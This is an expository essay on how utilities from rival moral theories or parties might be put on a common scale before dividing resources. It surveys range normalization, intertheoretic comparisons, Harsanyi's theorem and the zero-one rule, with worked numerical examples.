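# Normalizing utilities across rival value systems before dividing resources

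## Why utilities need a common scale before resources can be divided

Utility normalization is the choice of a common scale for numbers that represent different people's preferences or different moral outlooks. It is needed when several value systems have a claim on the same resources. A value system here is a moral theory, or a party's settled values, that ranks outcomes. The resources might be a foundation's yearly budget, or the matter and energy that a civilization could use over a very long future. A natural proposal is to score how good each possible division is according to each value system, add up the scores for each division, and pick the division with the largest total.

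Economists call such numbers utilities, and the rule that assigns them to outcomes a utility function. The proposal's weak point is that it adds utilities from different value systems, even though nothing in a utility function fixes the size of its unit. The total has no meaning until someone chooses a unit for each value system, and that choice can move nearly the whole resource from one claimant to another. Economists have long argued over whether anyone can compare one person's gain with another's. More recently, moral philosophers have encountered the same problem in asking what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is true.

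### From gambles to numbers

If a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, any three numbers in the right order can represent this ranking, such as 2, 1 and 0 or 500, 1 and 0. Economists call such numbers ordinal. They don't show how much better Cardiff is than Bangkok, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two pairs of options, one numbered 2 and 4, the other 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 doesn't change the ranking of the options, but it raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's.

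Gambles supply the missing information. Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that sends her to Cardiff with probability p and to Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the ticket when p is high and Bangkok when p is low, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. This equals the ticket's expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

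Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes C at least as well as B, and B at least as well as A, then she likes C at least as well as A.
- Continuity: for any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over the better and the worse is exactly as good to her.
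- Independence: if she likes B at least as well as A, then mixing the same chance of some third thing into both does not reverse her preference.

Given all four, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Other functions represent her preferences equally well. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be 4, again three quarters of the way up. The new numbers are 4u + 1, and they fit every choice she makes among lotteries as well as the old ones did. The same is true of any function a·u + b in which a is positive, and of no others. The ratios between gaps stay the same, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Whoever assigns the numbers can choose the zero point and the size of the unit freely.

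Some preferences have no utility function of this kind. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais described a case in which many people violate the independence condition. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But when a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, they prefer the remaining 33% chance of $2,500 to the remaining 34% chance of $2,400. Some also doubt the continuity condition, which a moral theory would violate if it ruled out an act whatever the odds and whatever the prize. The problem of finding a common scale concerns value systems that meet all four conditions, and meeting them does not reduce the problem.

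Thermometers also have an arbitrary zero and unit, but we can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit because two thermometers in the same bucket measure the same thing. Two people's utility functions have no such shared measurement. Suppose two travellers rank the three cities the same way, down to the same 3/4. For one, the cities may range from torment to the holiday of a lifetime, and for the other, from poor to slightly less poor. Both would make the same choice among any lotteries over the three cities, so we could not tell the two cases apart from a record of those choices, however long. Comparing their utilities therefore requires some further assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes.

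### One agent in doubt, or several parties

Philosophers begin with a single person's version of the problem. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20. She can eat out, or she can pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and learning more about malaria would not resolve that uncertainty.

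Their default answer is that she should maximize expected choice-worthiness. The choice-worthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given moral theory, and it plays the part that utility plays for the traveller. For each option, Alice multiplies its choice-worthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory (her degree of belief, between 0 and 1) and adds up the results:

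expected choice-worthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory i) × (choice-worthiness of A on theory i)

Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.2 in a demanding theory on which donating is far better than having a meal, and 0.8 in a relaxed theory on which the meal is a little better. If she weights each theory by her credence in it, she should donate if the gap between the two options on the demanding theory is more than four times the gap on the relaxed one. But each theory alone fixes only the ratios between its own gaps, not how they compare with the other theory's gaps. MacAskill and his co-authors call two theories unit-comparable when a ratio between a gap on one and a gap on the other has a meaning, and the weighting rule in its plain form requires unit-comparable theories.

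Some decisions do not need a common scale. In one example from the literature, Jane chooses between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. If animal welfare matters, the risotto is better, and if it does not, the two are equally good. No theory she takes seriously counts against the risotto, so she can order it without comparing the stakes across theories. Such comparison becomes unavoidable when theories favour different options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give an example from population ethics: an act that halves average wellbeing but quadruples the population, so that total wellbeing doubles. Average utilitarianism implies that the act is wrong, while total utilitarianism implies that it is wrong not to do it. It is not obvious which wrong is greater, or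 even how to find out.

In the other setting, several parties share something, and the weights represent each party's standing, whereas Alice's weights were her credences. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) retell David Pearce's case against settling such matters by vote. Four of five kindergarten children prefer a plan that gives them 1,001 toys each to one that gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness and is cured under the plan with fewer toys, but dies under the other. A majority vote would favour the extra toy. Choosing the plan that saves the child requires taking account of how much each child gains or loses, and comparing one child's loss with the gains of four others.

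*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a survey by the economist John Harsanyi, explains that utilitarians, who maximize a sum, must be able to compare differences in utility between people. They need not compare levels, that is, who is better off than whom. John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to the worst off, does require comparing levels. Each party's zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, but only the unit affects which option has the highest sum. Adding a constant to one party's utilities changes the total for every option by the same amount, whereas multiplying them by a constant greater than one makes all that party's gains and losses larger relative to everyone else's. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's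 *Social Choice Theory*.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors treat the two settings as one formal problem, with theories in place of people. The analogy holds for the question of units, but it has limits because a moral theory, unlike a party to a deal, cannot misstate its utilities or walk away.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

Why add utilities in the first place? The best-known argument comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. An older generation of economists had thought of social welfare as a sum of individual utilities that people could measure and compare by intuition. The followers of Vilfredo Pareto had discredited that idea, and Abram Bergson had put a much looser one in its place: welfare as any mathematical function at all, chosen to fit one's ethical judgments. Harsanyi recovered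 the sum from two assumptions. Each person's ranking of lotteries, and the ranking for society as a whole, must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. And if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it must be at least as good for society, and better if it is better for someone. (This is a form of the Pareto principle.) It follows that society's ranking goes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

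U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to derive this. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. On a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1, Ann rates an apple at *a* and Bob rates a strawberry at *s*. They then ask how good it is overall to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

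Imagine two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has any reason to care which toss takes place, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good. Set the overall value of two coconuts at 0. The together toss is then worth half the value of "Ann apple, Bob strawberry", and the apart toss is worth half the value of "Ann apple, Bob coconut" plus half the value of "Ann coconut, Bob strawberry". Since the tosses are equally good, the value of "Ann apple, Bob strawberry" is the sum of the values of the other two outcomes.

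Let w be the overall value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. If Bob still gets a coconut, only Ann's ranking matters, so giving her an apple instead of a banana is worth aw. Similarly, Bob's strawberry is worth sv, where v is the overall value of giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. The answer is aw + sv.

The two assumptions do not determine w and v. The weights must add up to 1, but they could be 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01. Because Harsanyi does not identify the weights, Peitler and Schlag add axioms that do. Karni and Weymark (2024) point out in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* that the size of the weights also depends on which of the many possible utility functions one picks for each person. For example, doubling Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves society's ranking unchanged. Mononen makes the point more generally in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*: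 within expected utility theory, nobody can separate a person's weight from that person's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can even eliminate the weights by rescaling each person's utilities until an unweighted sum gives the right answer. Requiring equal weights therefore does not constrain how influence is divided until the units of utility are fixed.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the different objection that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being even within one life, since they might reflect a person's caution about risk as much as the goodness of the outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on this point. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical quantity precisely enough for gamble-based utilities to mismeasure it. But on comparisons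 between people, she accepts the criticism that a sum of separately derived utilities is not even well defined, and that Harsanyi reached at most a weighted utilitarianism, which leaves the weights unsettled.

### Two value systems and one resource

In a simple example, two value systems with equal weight divide one unit of resource. The linear view gets x, the diminishing view gets y, and x + y = 1. Every extra bit of resource is worth the same on the linear view, whose utility is x, and less than the last on the diminishing view, whose utility is √y. Someone who holds the linear view is indifferent between half the resource for certain and an even chance of all or nothing. Someone who holds the diminishing view would accept as little as a quarter for certain instead of the same gamble, because √0.25 = 0.5, which is the gamble's expected utility.

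Now multiply the linear view's numbers by a positive constant k. Since x = 1 − y, the total is

k(1 − y) + √y

Giving the diminishing view slightly more adds utility at the rate 1/(2√y) and costs utility at the rate k. The total is largest where the two rates are equal, which is at

y = 1/(4k²)

For k below 0.5 the formula gives more than the whole resource, so y stops at 1.

| k | Share of the diminishing view | Share of the linear view |
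|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 99.75% |

Both views are the same in every row. Whether k is 0.5 or 10, half the resource for certain is as good on the linear view as a 50% chance of all of it. Changing k doesn't affect how the linear view ranks other gambles either.

Treating k = 1 as the neutral case requires an argument, because the division produced by the plain formulas x and √y depends on the unit used to measure the resource. If we measure it in hundredths, so that x + y = 100, and keep the formulas the same, maximizing the total gives the diminishing view a quarter of one hundredth, or 0.25% of the resource. This is the same share it receives when k = 10 in the original unit, because the change of unit makes the linear view's numbers a hundred times larger and the diminishing view's only ten times larger.

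Assigning weights to the value systems doesn't remove the need for a common scale. Multiplying one system's utilities by k = 10 and weighting both systems equally leads to the same division as using k = 1 with weights of 10/11 and 1/11. Two people could therefore agree on every share while one insists that the systems count equally and the other that they count ten to one.

Even a perfect common scale would not guarantee that both sides get something. Let two linear views share the resource, on a scale that everyone accepts, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. If the heavier view gets x, the total is

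0.51x + 0.49(1 − x) = 0.49 + 0.02x

This keeps rising until x = 1, so the heavier view receives everything even though its weight is only 0.02 larger. Any other unequal weights have the same effect. With equal weights, every division has the same total, so the sum gives no reason to choose one over another. If both views had square-root utilities, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would split the resource about 52 to 48. The sharing in the table therefore comes from the curve of the square root, not from adding the utilities. Anyone who thinks that two linear views should each receive a part needs some principle besides the largest total.

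There are five positions on the choice of k. Some philosophers hold that one value system can really have more at stake in a decision than another, so the right k is a matter of fact. Supporters of range normalization rescale each utility function so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every value system. Supporters of variance normalization instead equalize the variance of utility across all the options, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Those who prefer the Borda rule, a method borrowed from voting, ignore the size of the gaps and score each option by how many options a value system ranks below it and how many above. Those who think that no common scale exists use rules that don't need one, such as bargaining solutions that give the same result whatever k is, or dividing the resource in proportion to weight.

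## The view that some value systems really have more at stake

If there is a fact about the right k, then k is a quantity to be discovered, like the ratio of two masses. Some philosophers think there is no such fact. John Broome, quoted in MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), likens averaging an amount of wellbeing with an amount of wellbeing per person to averaging a distance with a speed. MacAskill and colleagues give the fullest defence of real comparisons, for the case of one person who is unsure which moral theory is right.

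### Comparisons people already make

People easily understand comparisons of the strength of reasons across moral outlooks. For example, someone might say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination, or that the duty to give to development charities is much stronger if Peter Singer is right about global poverty than if he is wrong.

A sceptic can reply that the remarks only report rankings. Perhaps James places extramarital sex around the 40th percentile of all options, counting from the worst, and Jane places it around the 20th. But rankings don't explain another common judgment, because they don't measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose a diner thinks animals probably have no rights, in which case ordering factory-farmed chicken is slightly better than not ordering it. It still seems that she should order something else,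 because the wrong would be serious if animals do have rights, and the benefit is small if they don't.

Comparisons look most secure when two theories differ on a single point. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts each animal at half the value of a human. A world of 100 humans is worth 100 on either theory. Adding 800 animals leaves its value at 100 on the first theory but raises it to 500 on the second. Suppose the only other option is an empty world, worth 0 on both. Range normalization would then shrink the second theory's 500 to 100, making the 100 humans worth only 20. Anyone who came to care about animals would have to conclude that people matter a fifth as much as she had thought.

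The same complaint applies to any rule that sets the scale using only the shape of the utility function. Meursault, in another of their examples, stops believing in the value of art, then in the value of other people's interests, and finally in the value of his own happiness. He would naturally say that less and less was at stake. But such a rule scales up his remaining values each time to compensate, so the stakes stay the same until he loses the last value, when they drop to zero.

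In MacAskill and colleagues' most ambitious example, Sophie values a friend's welfare at, say, three times a stranger's, and then comes to believe that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might decide that friendship adds no value, lowering her friends to the level of strangers, or that she stands to all people as she stands to her friends, raising strangers to the level of friends. The two resulting theories rank every option and every lottery identically, so no choice among gambles could distinguish them. But differences in value are three times as large on the second theory, which MacAskill and colleagues call an amplified version of the first.

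They argue that the difference is real. On the first theory, the only reason to save a stranger is the welfare gained, while on the second, Sophie's relationship to the stranger is a further reason. She could fittingly respond to the first theory with disappointment and to the second with a new sense of connection. They add that if Sophie also had credence in some rival theory, the second, amplified theory would outweigh it in more conflicts. This assumes that the sizes are comparable, so it can't help show that they are. The difference in reasons is better evidence. The argument that units are arbitrary depended on the claim that a theory is nothing more than its ranking of gambles, but Sophie's two theories have different explanations for the same ranking.

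### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues draw on a debate in metaphysics about mass to explain what could make such a comparison true. Comparativists think that the basic facts are relations, such as one object being heavier than another, and that "4 kg" is shorthand for a pattern of such relations. Absolutists think that each object has a mass of its own and that the relations follow from these masses. The two sides disagree about whether everything in the universe could have been twice as massive. Absolutists think this describes a different universe, while comparativists think it describes no difference because every relation stays the same.

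The philosopher Brent Mundy developed an absolutist theory in which the basic relations hold between masses themselves, which exist whether or not any object has them. MacAskill and his co-authors treat choice-worthiness in the same way. Degrees of choice-worthiness are properties of options, and the same degrees are available whichever moral theory is true. Suppose A is better than B on one theory and C is better than D on another. The two gaps are equal if the degrees A and B would have if the first theory were true are as far apart as the degrees C and D would have if the second were true. Doubling every gap in a theory produces a different theory, just as doubling every mass produces a different universe.

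The account requires a belief in abstract properties, which its proponents consider a small addition for anyone who already believes in moral facts. A greater difficulty is that choice-worthiness can't be compared across theories the way the weights of two objects can be compared on a pair of scales. At most one of two conflicting moral theories is true, so no one can ever directly compare an option's degree of choice-worthiness on one theory with its degree on the other.

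MacAskill and colleagues therefore treat each amplification as a separate theory, to be judged by intuition and argument like any other claim in ethics. They illustrate this with prioritarianism, the view that a gain in wellbeing matters more the worse off the person is. On one version, an extra healthy year for a typical resident of a rich country has about as much value as it does under utilitarianism. On another, it has a million times as much, which is much less plausible. Such judgments can rule out extreme values of k, but they still leave a wide range. In his 2014 thesis, MacAskill also advised against being certain of absolutism. He proposed keeping some credence in the possibility that theories are incomparable, and using variance normalization, an artificial scale, as a fallback for that part.

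### Anchoring two theories at a shared judgment

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli had earlier suggested a more practical method: find two options that are equally far apart on both theories, and use that gap as the common unit. As MacAskill and colleagues reconstruct it, Sepielli's version identifies such a gap from the ratios that each utility function does fix. For some options A, B and C, if

[u₁(A) − u₁(B)] / [u₁(B) − u₁(C)] = [u₂(A) − u₂(B)] / [u₂(B) − u₂(C)]

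then u₁(A) − u₁(B) = u₂(A) − u₂(B).

They test this on utilitarianism and a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its wellbeing, with wellbeing measured in years lived. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each nine more years. On either theory, saving both is twice as good as saving one, so the ratios match and saving the second person can serve as the anchor. Saving her is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units.

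If Annie and Betty are 64, the ratios match just as well. The second life is still worth 9 under utilitarianism, but under prioritarianism it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit now equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18.) Sepielli withdrew the proposal because the two answers are inconsistent.

The linear and diminishing views have the same shapes as these two theories, so the running example shows how much the division depends on the anchor. Suppose the anchor is the judgment that a little more resource is worth the same on both views when the diminishing view has a share s. This sets k at 1/(2√s). The formula for the diminishing view's share, 1/(4k²), then gives s, so choosing the anchor also chooses the division. An anchor at a tenth of the resource gives the diminishing view a tenth, and an anchor at a half gives it a half.

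Average and total utilitarianism raise the problem on a larger scale. One person's enjoyment of a cup of tea adds the same amount to total wellbeing however many people exist, but it adds less to average wellbeing as the population grows. In a world of one person, it adds equally to both, so using the cup of tea as the anchor makes one unit of average wellbeing worth one unit of total wellbeing. In a world of 10^100 people, the same anchor makes one unit of average wellbeing worth 10^100 units of total wellbeing.

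Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, puts numbers on the earlier case of halved average wellbeing and a quadrupled population, with a policy that takes the population from 6 billion to 24 billion. If people now have wellbeing h each, the average falls by h/2 while the total rises by 6 billion × h. Whether the policy maximizes expected choice-worthiness depends almost entirely on the anchor:

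| Population at which the theories are matched | Credence in total utilitarianism needed to favour the policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than about 1 in 12 billion |
| 6 billion | More than 1 in 3 |
| 10^100 | All but about 1 part in 10^90 |

A rate that gives a sensible compromise at one population size fails at others, so the reasonable result in the middle row doesn't justify matching the theories at the actual population. An example in MacAskill's thesis shows the problem. Option A creates N people with wellbeing 100, B creates 10N people with wellbeing 99, and C creates 1,000N people with wellbeing 1. Average utilitarianism favours A and total utilitarianism favours C, but B is 99% as good as the best option on each theory. B therefore seems the obvious choice for someone evenly divided between the two, whatever N is.

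Let one unit of average wellbeing be worth M units of total wellbeing. Then B has the highest expected value only if M is between about 0.1N and 890N. M must be below 890 when N is 1 and above 10^99 when N is 10^100, so no single M works for both. The thesis compares N = 1 with N = 1,000, which is too small a difference to create this conflict, since any M between about 102 and 890 works for both. The conflict arises once the two populations differ by a factor of about 8,700.

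### What defenders can reply

These cases refute a method of finding the scale, but a defender can say that the scale still exists. On the universal scale account, an anchor at age 16 and an anchor at age 64 define two different prioritarian theories, and a person can have some credence in each. She no longer asserts that one unit is worth both 9 and 16.5, so the contradiction disappears.

Defenders can also argue that nothing is wrong with one theory dominating. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists ruled this out, it would have dominated any expected value calculation, but that was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a moral theory with higher stakes should likewise carry more weight, and they report that Hilary Greaves and Toby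 Ord are inclined to accept such dominance for total utilitarianism. (Whether a tiny credence should ever be decisive, a result philosophers call fanatical, is a separate dispute.) This reply would work if we knew the scale, but it doesn't help us choose between the first and last rows of the table, where opposite theories dominate.

Ross also suggested working backwards from judgments about what a person should do. If someone should follow a theory they hold with 10% credence over a rival they hold with 90%, the difference in value between the options must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. Perhaps someone with 20% credence in Singer's view should give to the poor, but we think so because we already take the stakes on his view to be high.

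### Comparisons within families of theories

A more modest defence gives up the search for a scale that covers every theory. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is sure that pleasure is valuable in itself but unsure whether beauty is too. Her credence is p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in one that values both. The second theory has its own exchange rate between the two goods, and we can choose units that make it one to one. Since pleasure has the same value on both theories, she can calculate:

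expected value = pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

If p is 0.75, an option with 10 units of pleasure beats one with 4 units of pleasure and 20 of beauty by 10 to 9, without any normalization rule.

Tarsney calls a group of theories with enough in common for such calculations a comparability class. These comparisons rely on a good that the theories value for the same reason, which is a stronger link than a matching ratio. The link can still fail if the theories explain value differently. Clara might believe in the pleasure-only theory assuming that value is independent of anyone's attitudes, and in the broader theory assuming that morality is only the pursuit of what people happen to care about. A unit of pleasure might then differ in value between the two theories. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) therefore bases comparisons on the whole content of a theory, including its explanation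 of why things have value.

Sometimes the content of two theories narrows the comparison between them only to a range. Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice the weight of people above it. The second theory might give the worse off more weight than utilitarianism does, because deprivation is an extra evil, or give the better off less, because they can no longer demand equal concern. If the theory offers no explanation, Tarsney suggests assuming that it gives the worse off at least as much weight as utilitarianism does, and the better off no more. The worse off then count for between one and two times as much as they do under utilitarianism.

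This is often enough to decide. Suppose Simone is evenly divided and can help either a person below the threshold or a person above it, who would benefit more. If the larger benefit is less than 1.33 times the smaller, she should help the worse-off person on any scale in the range. If it is more than 1.5 times the smaller, she should help the better-off person. The exact scale matters only between these figures. The same two assumptions narrow the scale less for square-root prioritarianism. If wellbeing runs from 1 to 100, they leave a tenfold range of scales, and a tenfold change in k can change the diminishing view's share by a factor of a hundred.

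MacAskill and colleagues doubt that comparing theories by the goods they share always gives consistent results. Three theories could each value two of pleasure, knowledge and beauty. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good keeps its value across theories, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that someone with these beliefs needs an explanation of why a good changes its value between theories. His critics reply that this answer assumes the comparisons in dispute.

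The objection weakens the modest claim less, since Tarsney requires the exchange rates to be consistent and concedes that comparability classes may be few and small. He argues only that being unable to compare a utilitarian with a Kantian is no reason to reject the comparison in Clara's case. When value systems fall into different classes, he thinks a person may have to act on her best guess about which class contains the truth.

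### When a comparison is justified

Even if there are facts about the scale, a person needs a reason to believe she has found them. In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) asks when she has such a reason. He is responding to Jennifer Rose Carr, who proposed that people avoid the problem by spreading their credence over possible values of their options, without thinking about theories.

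His first character, Extani, doesn't know whether eating fish is permissible, because he can't decide between Singer and W. D. Ross, an earlier moral philosopher. Suppose he finds a utility function published by Singer and another in an old manuscript of Ross's. He could then calculate without mentioning a theory, but that wouldn't help him, because he would have no reason to think that the two functions use the same unit.

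Inti has the same question, but her doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions. Assuming first that animal suffering is negligible, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, where 0 is a morally neutral act. Then she supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Going without the fish would frustrate her just as much as before, so she keeps that at −1 and, using the same unit, rates eating it at −6. With equal credence in both hypotheses, eating scores −2.5 and avoiding scores −1, so she should leave the fish. Aboodi considers her comparison justified because she built both hypotheses from a single unit. (Whether a unit of this kind reflects a fact or is only her own construction is a further question.)

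Parties who share a resource are usually in Extani's position. Each has a utility function that reflects its own values, and nobody built these functions from a common unit. The case for real comparisons is therefore strongest when one person is unsure about closely related theories, and weaker when groups with separate traditions divide a resource.

### What real stakes imply for the shares

Suppose the linear view really has ten times the stakes, meaning that the gap between receiving nothing and receiving everything is ten times as large on it as on the diminishing view. Then k is 10, and defenders of real comparisons who maximize the sum must accept that the linear view should get 99.75% of the resource. This division gives a total utility of 10.025, compared with about 5.7 for an equal split. The diminishing view gets only 5% of the utility it would have had from the whole resource,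 but if it were given more, the linear view would lose more utility than the diminishing view gained.

If k is uncertain, the division also depends on which view's unit is held fixed. Suppose someone gives equal probability to the stakes being the same on both views and to their being ten times as high on the linear view. If she fixes the diminishing view's unit, the linear view's multiplier is 1 or 10, with an average of 5.5, and the diminishing view gets 0.83% of the resource. If she fixes the linear view's unit, the diminishing view's multiplier is 1 or 0.1, with an average of 0.55, and the diminishing view gets 7.6%. Both calculations use the same ratios and probabilities. On the universal scale account, one of the two units may really be the fixed one, but she would need to know which before she could divide the resource.

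## Equalizing the distance between best and worst

Range normalization replaces the search for the right k with a calculation. For each value system, subtract the utility of the worst option from the utility of every option, then divide by the gap between the best and the worst:

normalized utility of A = [u(A) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]

The worst option now scores 0, the best scores 1, and the rest fall in between. The original scale doesn't matter, because the subtraction removes any added constant and the division removes any multiplier. For the traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, Bangkok scores 0.75 whichever of her earlier scales is used. A value system that is indifferent between all the options can't be normalized this way, because the gap between its best and worst is zero, but it doesn't affect the choice anyway.

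In the running example, the worst outcome on each view is getting nothing and the best is getting everything. The linear view's utility, x, and the diminishing view's, √y, both run from 0 to 1, so they are already normalized and k = 1. The diminishing view gets 25% of the resource and the linear view gets 75%. Total utility is 1.25, against about 1.21 for an equal split. Measuring the resource in hundredths no longer changes the shares, because dividing by the range cancels the larger numbers.

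### The zero-one rule, Lockhart's principle and range voting

Economists call this the "zero-one rule", and they call maximizing the sum of the normalized utilities "relative utilitarianism". The philosopher Ted Lockhart applied the idea to moral uncertainty in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. A person following it treats each theory's most right option in a situation as equally right, and does the same with each theory's least right option.

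MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the principle with two theories, each held with 50% credence:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2, rescaled to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Before rescaling, C beats B by 50 to 49.5 because Theory 2 happens to use larger numbers. After rescaling, B scores 9, while A and C score 5 each. B is nearly the best option on both theories, so the result looks like a sensible compromise.

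Range voting works in a similar way. Each voter gives every candidate a score between fixed limits, such as 0 and 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A voter can show that she likes one candidate nearly as much as another, but she can't show that the election matters more to her than to other voters.

### The analogy with equal votes

Lockhart expected critics to complain that he had invented the principle just to make compromises between moral theories possible. He answered that it was "a principle of fair competition among moral theories". Democracies count votes equally however strongly the voters feel, and he thought theories should compete on the same terms.

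MacAskill and colleagues point out that the principle could be either a claim about how theories really compare or advice for cases where they aren't comparable. Lockhart's analogy supports only the advice. Giving two citizens one vote each doesn't show that they care equally about the result, and a person isn't being unfair to a theory by reporting that little is at stake on it. The analogy fits better when the claimants are people or groups. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors note that even if one party really has far stronger preferences than everyone else, one might think it unfair to let that party dominate, and so scale its utilities down. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) also mentions the practical benefit that nobody can overshadow the others merely by reporting enormous numbers.

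Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give "equal influence" an exact meaning. A flat utility function, which gives every option the same value, has no influence on a decision, so one can measure a value system's influence by how far its utility function is from the nearest flat one. Suppose the distance between two functions is the largest difference between them at any single option. The nearest flat function then lies halfway between the best and worst values, at a distance of half the range, so two value systems have equal influence when their utility functions have the same range. Other measures of distance lead to other rules, and they prefer one that leads to variance normalization.

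Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli considered the choice of best and worst arbitrary, and pointed out that one could instead equalize the gap between the average option and one of the extremes. Range normalization has an advantage over those alternatives, however. One theory might rate 99 options at 1 and one at 0, while its mirror image rates 99 at 0 and one at 1. Equalizing the gap between average and best would make the difference between 0 and 1 count 99 times as much on the first theory as on the second, whereas range normalization treats the two alike.

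### Hausman's argument from preference satisfaction

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued that if a person's well-being is the extent to which her preferences are satisfied, then the zero-one rule is the only way to compare well-being between people.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, reconstructs the reasoning. Suppose you and John each have the option you would choose over every other. If only choices count, nothing could justify saying that one of you is better off, so you must be equally well off. The same holds if you both have your worst options. Gambles then fix the values of the options in between, as they did for the traveller's three cities.

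Hausman presented the zero-one rule as part of an argument against the preference theory of well-being, not as a recommendation. In a reply, Weintraub (1996) reports the rest of Hausman's argument, that the rule is unfair and that a conception of well-being that allows no ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, explains that Hausman accepted the 0 and the 1 as measures of preference satisfaction but denied that preference satisfaction is what utilitarian economics needs to measure. Sevilla gives a reason to agree with Hausman. If John is depressed even with his best option while you are happy with yours, the zero-one rule still counts you as equally well off.

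Weintraub thinks that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also reject the claim that it is the only possible rule. One weakness is the step about best options, since you and John may differ in how you rate everything else. He may find most options nearly as good as his favourite, while you find most of them dismal. This difference is also a fact about choices, because it shows in the gambles each of you would accept, and rules such as variance normalization use it. Excluding it requires the further premise that complete satisfaction amounts to the same thing for everyone.

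### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum of utilities but does not determine the weights. Several economists have added assumptions that make the weights equal on the zero-one scale. Karni and Weymark's version is the easiest to follow.

They begin by defining strength of preference. If moving from one lottery to another is as good for someone as a 10-point rise in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst, her preference for the second lottery has a strength of 0.1. They then add an axiom of impartiality to Harsanyi's assumptions. When two people disagree about a pair of lotteries, with equal strength, and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too. (A technical condition ensures that such conflicts exist for every pair of people.)

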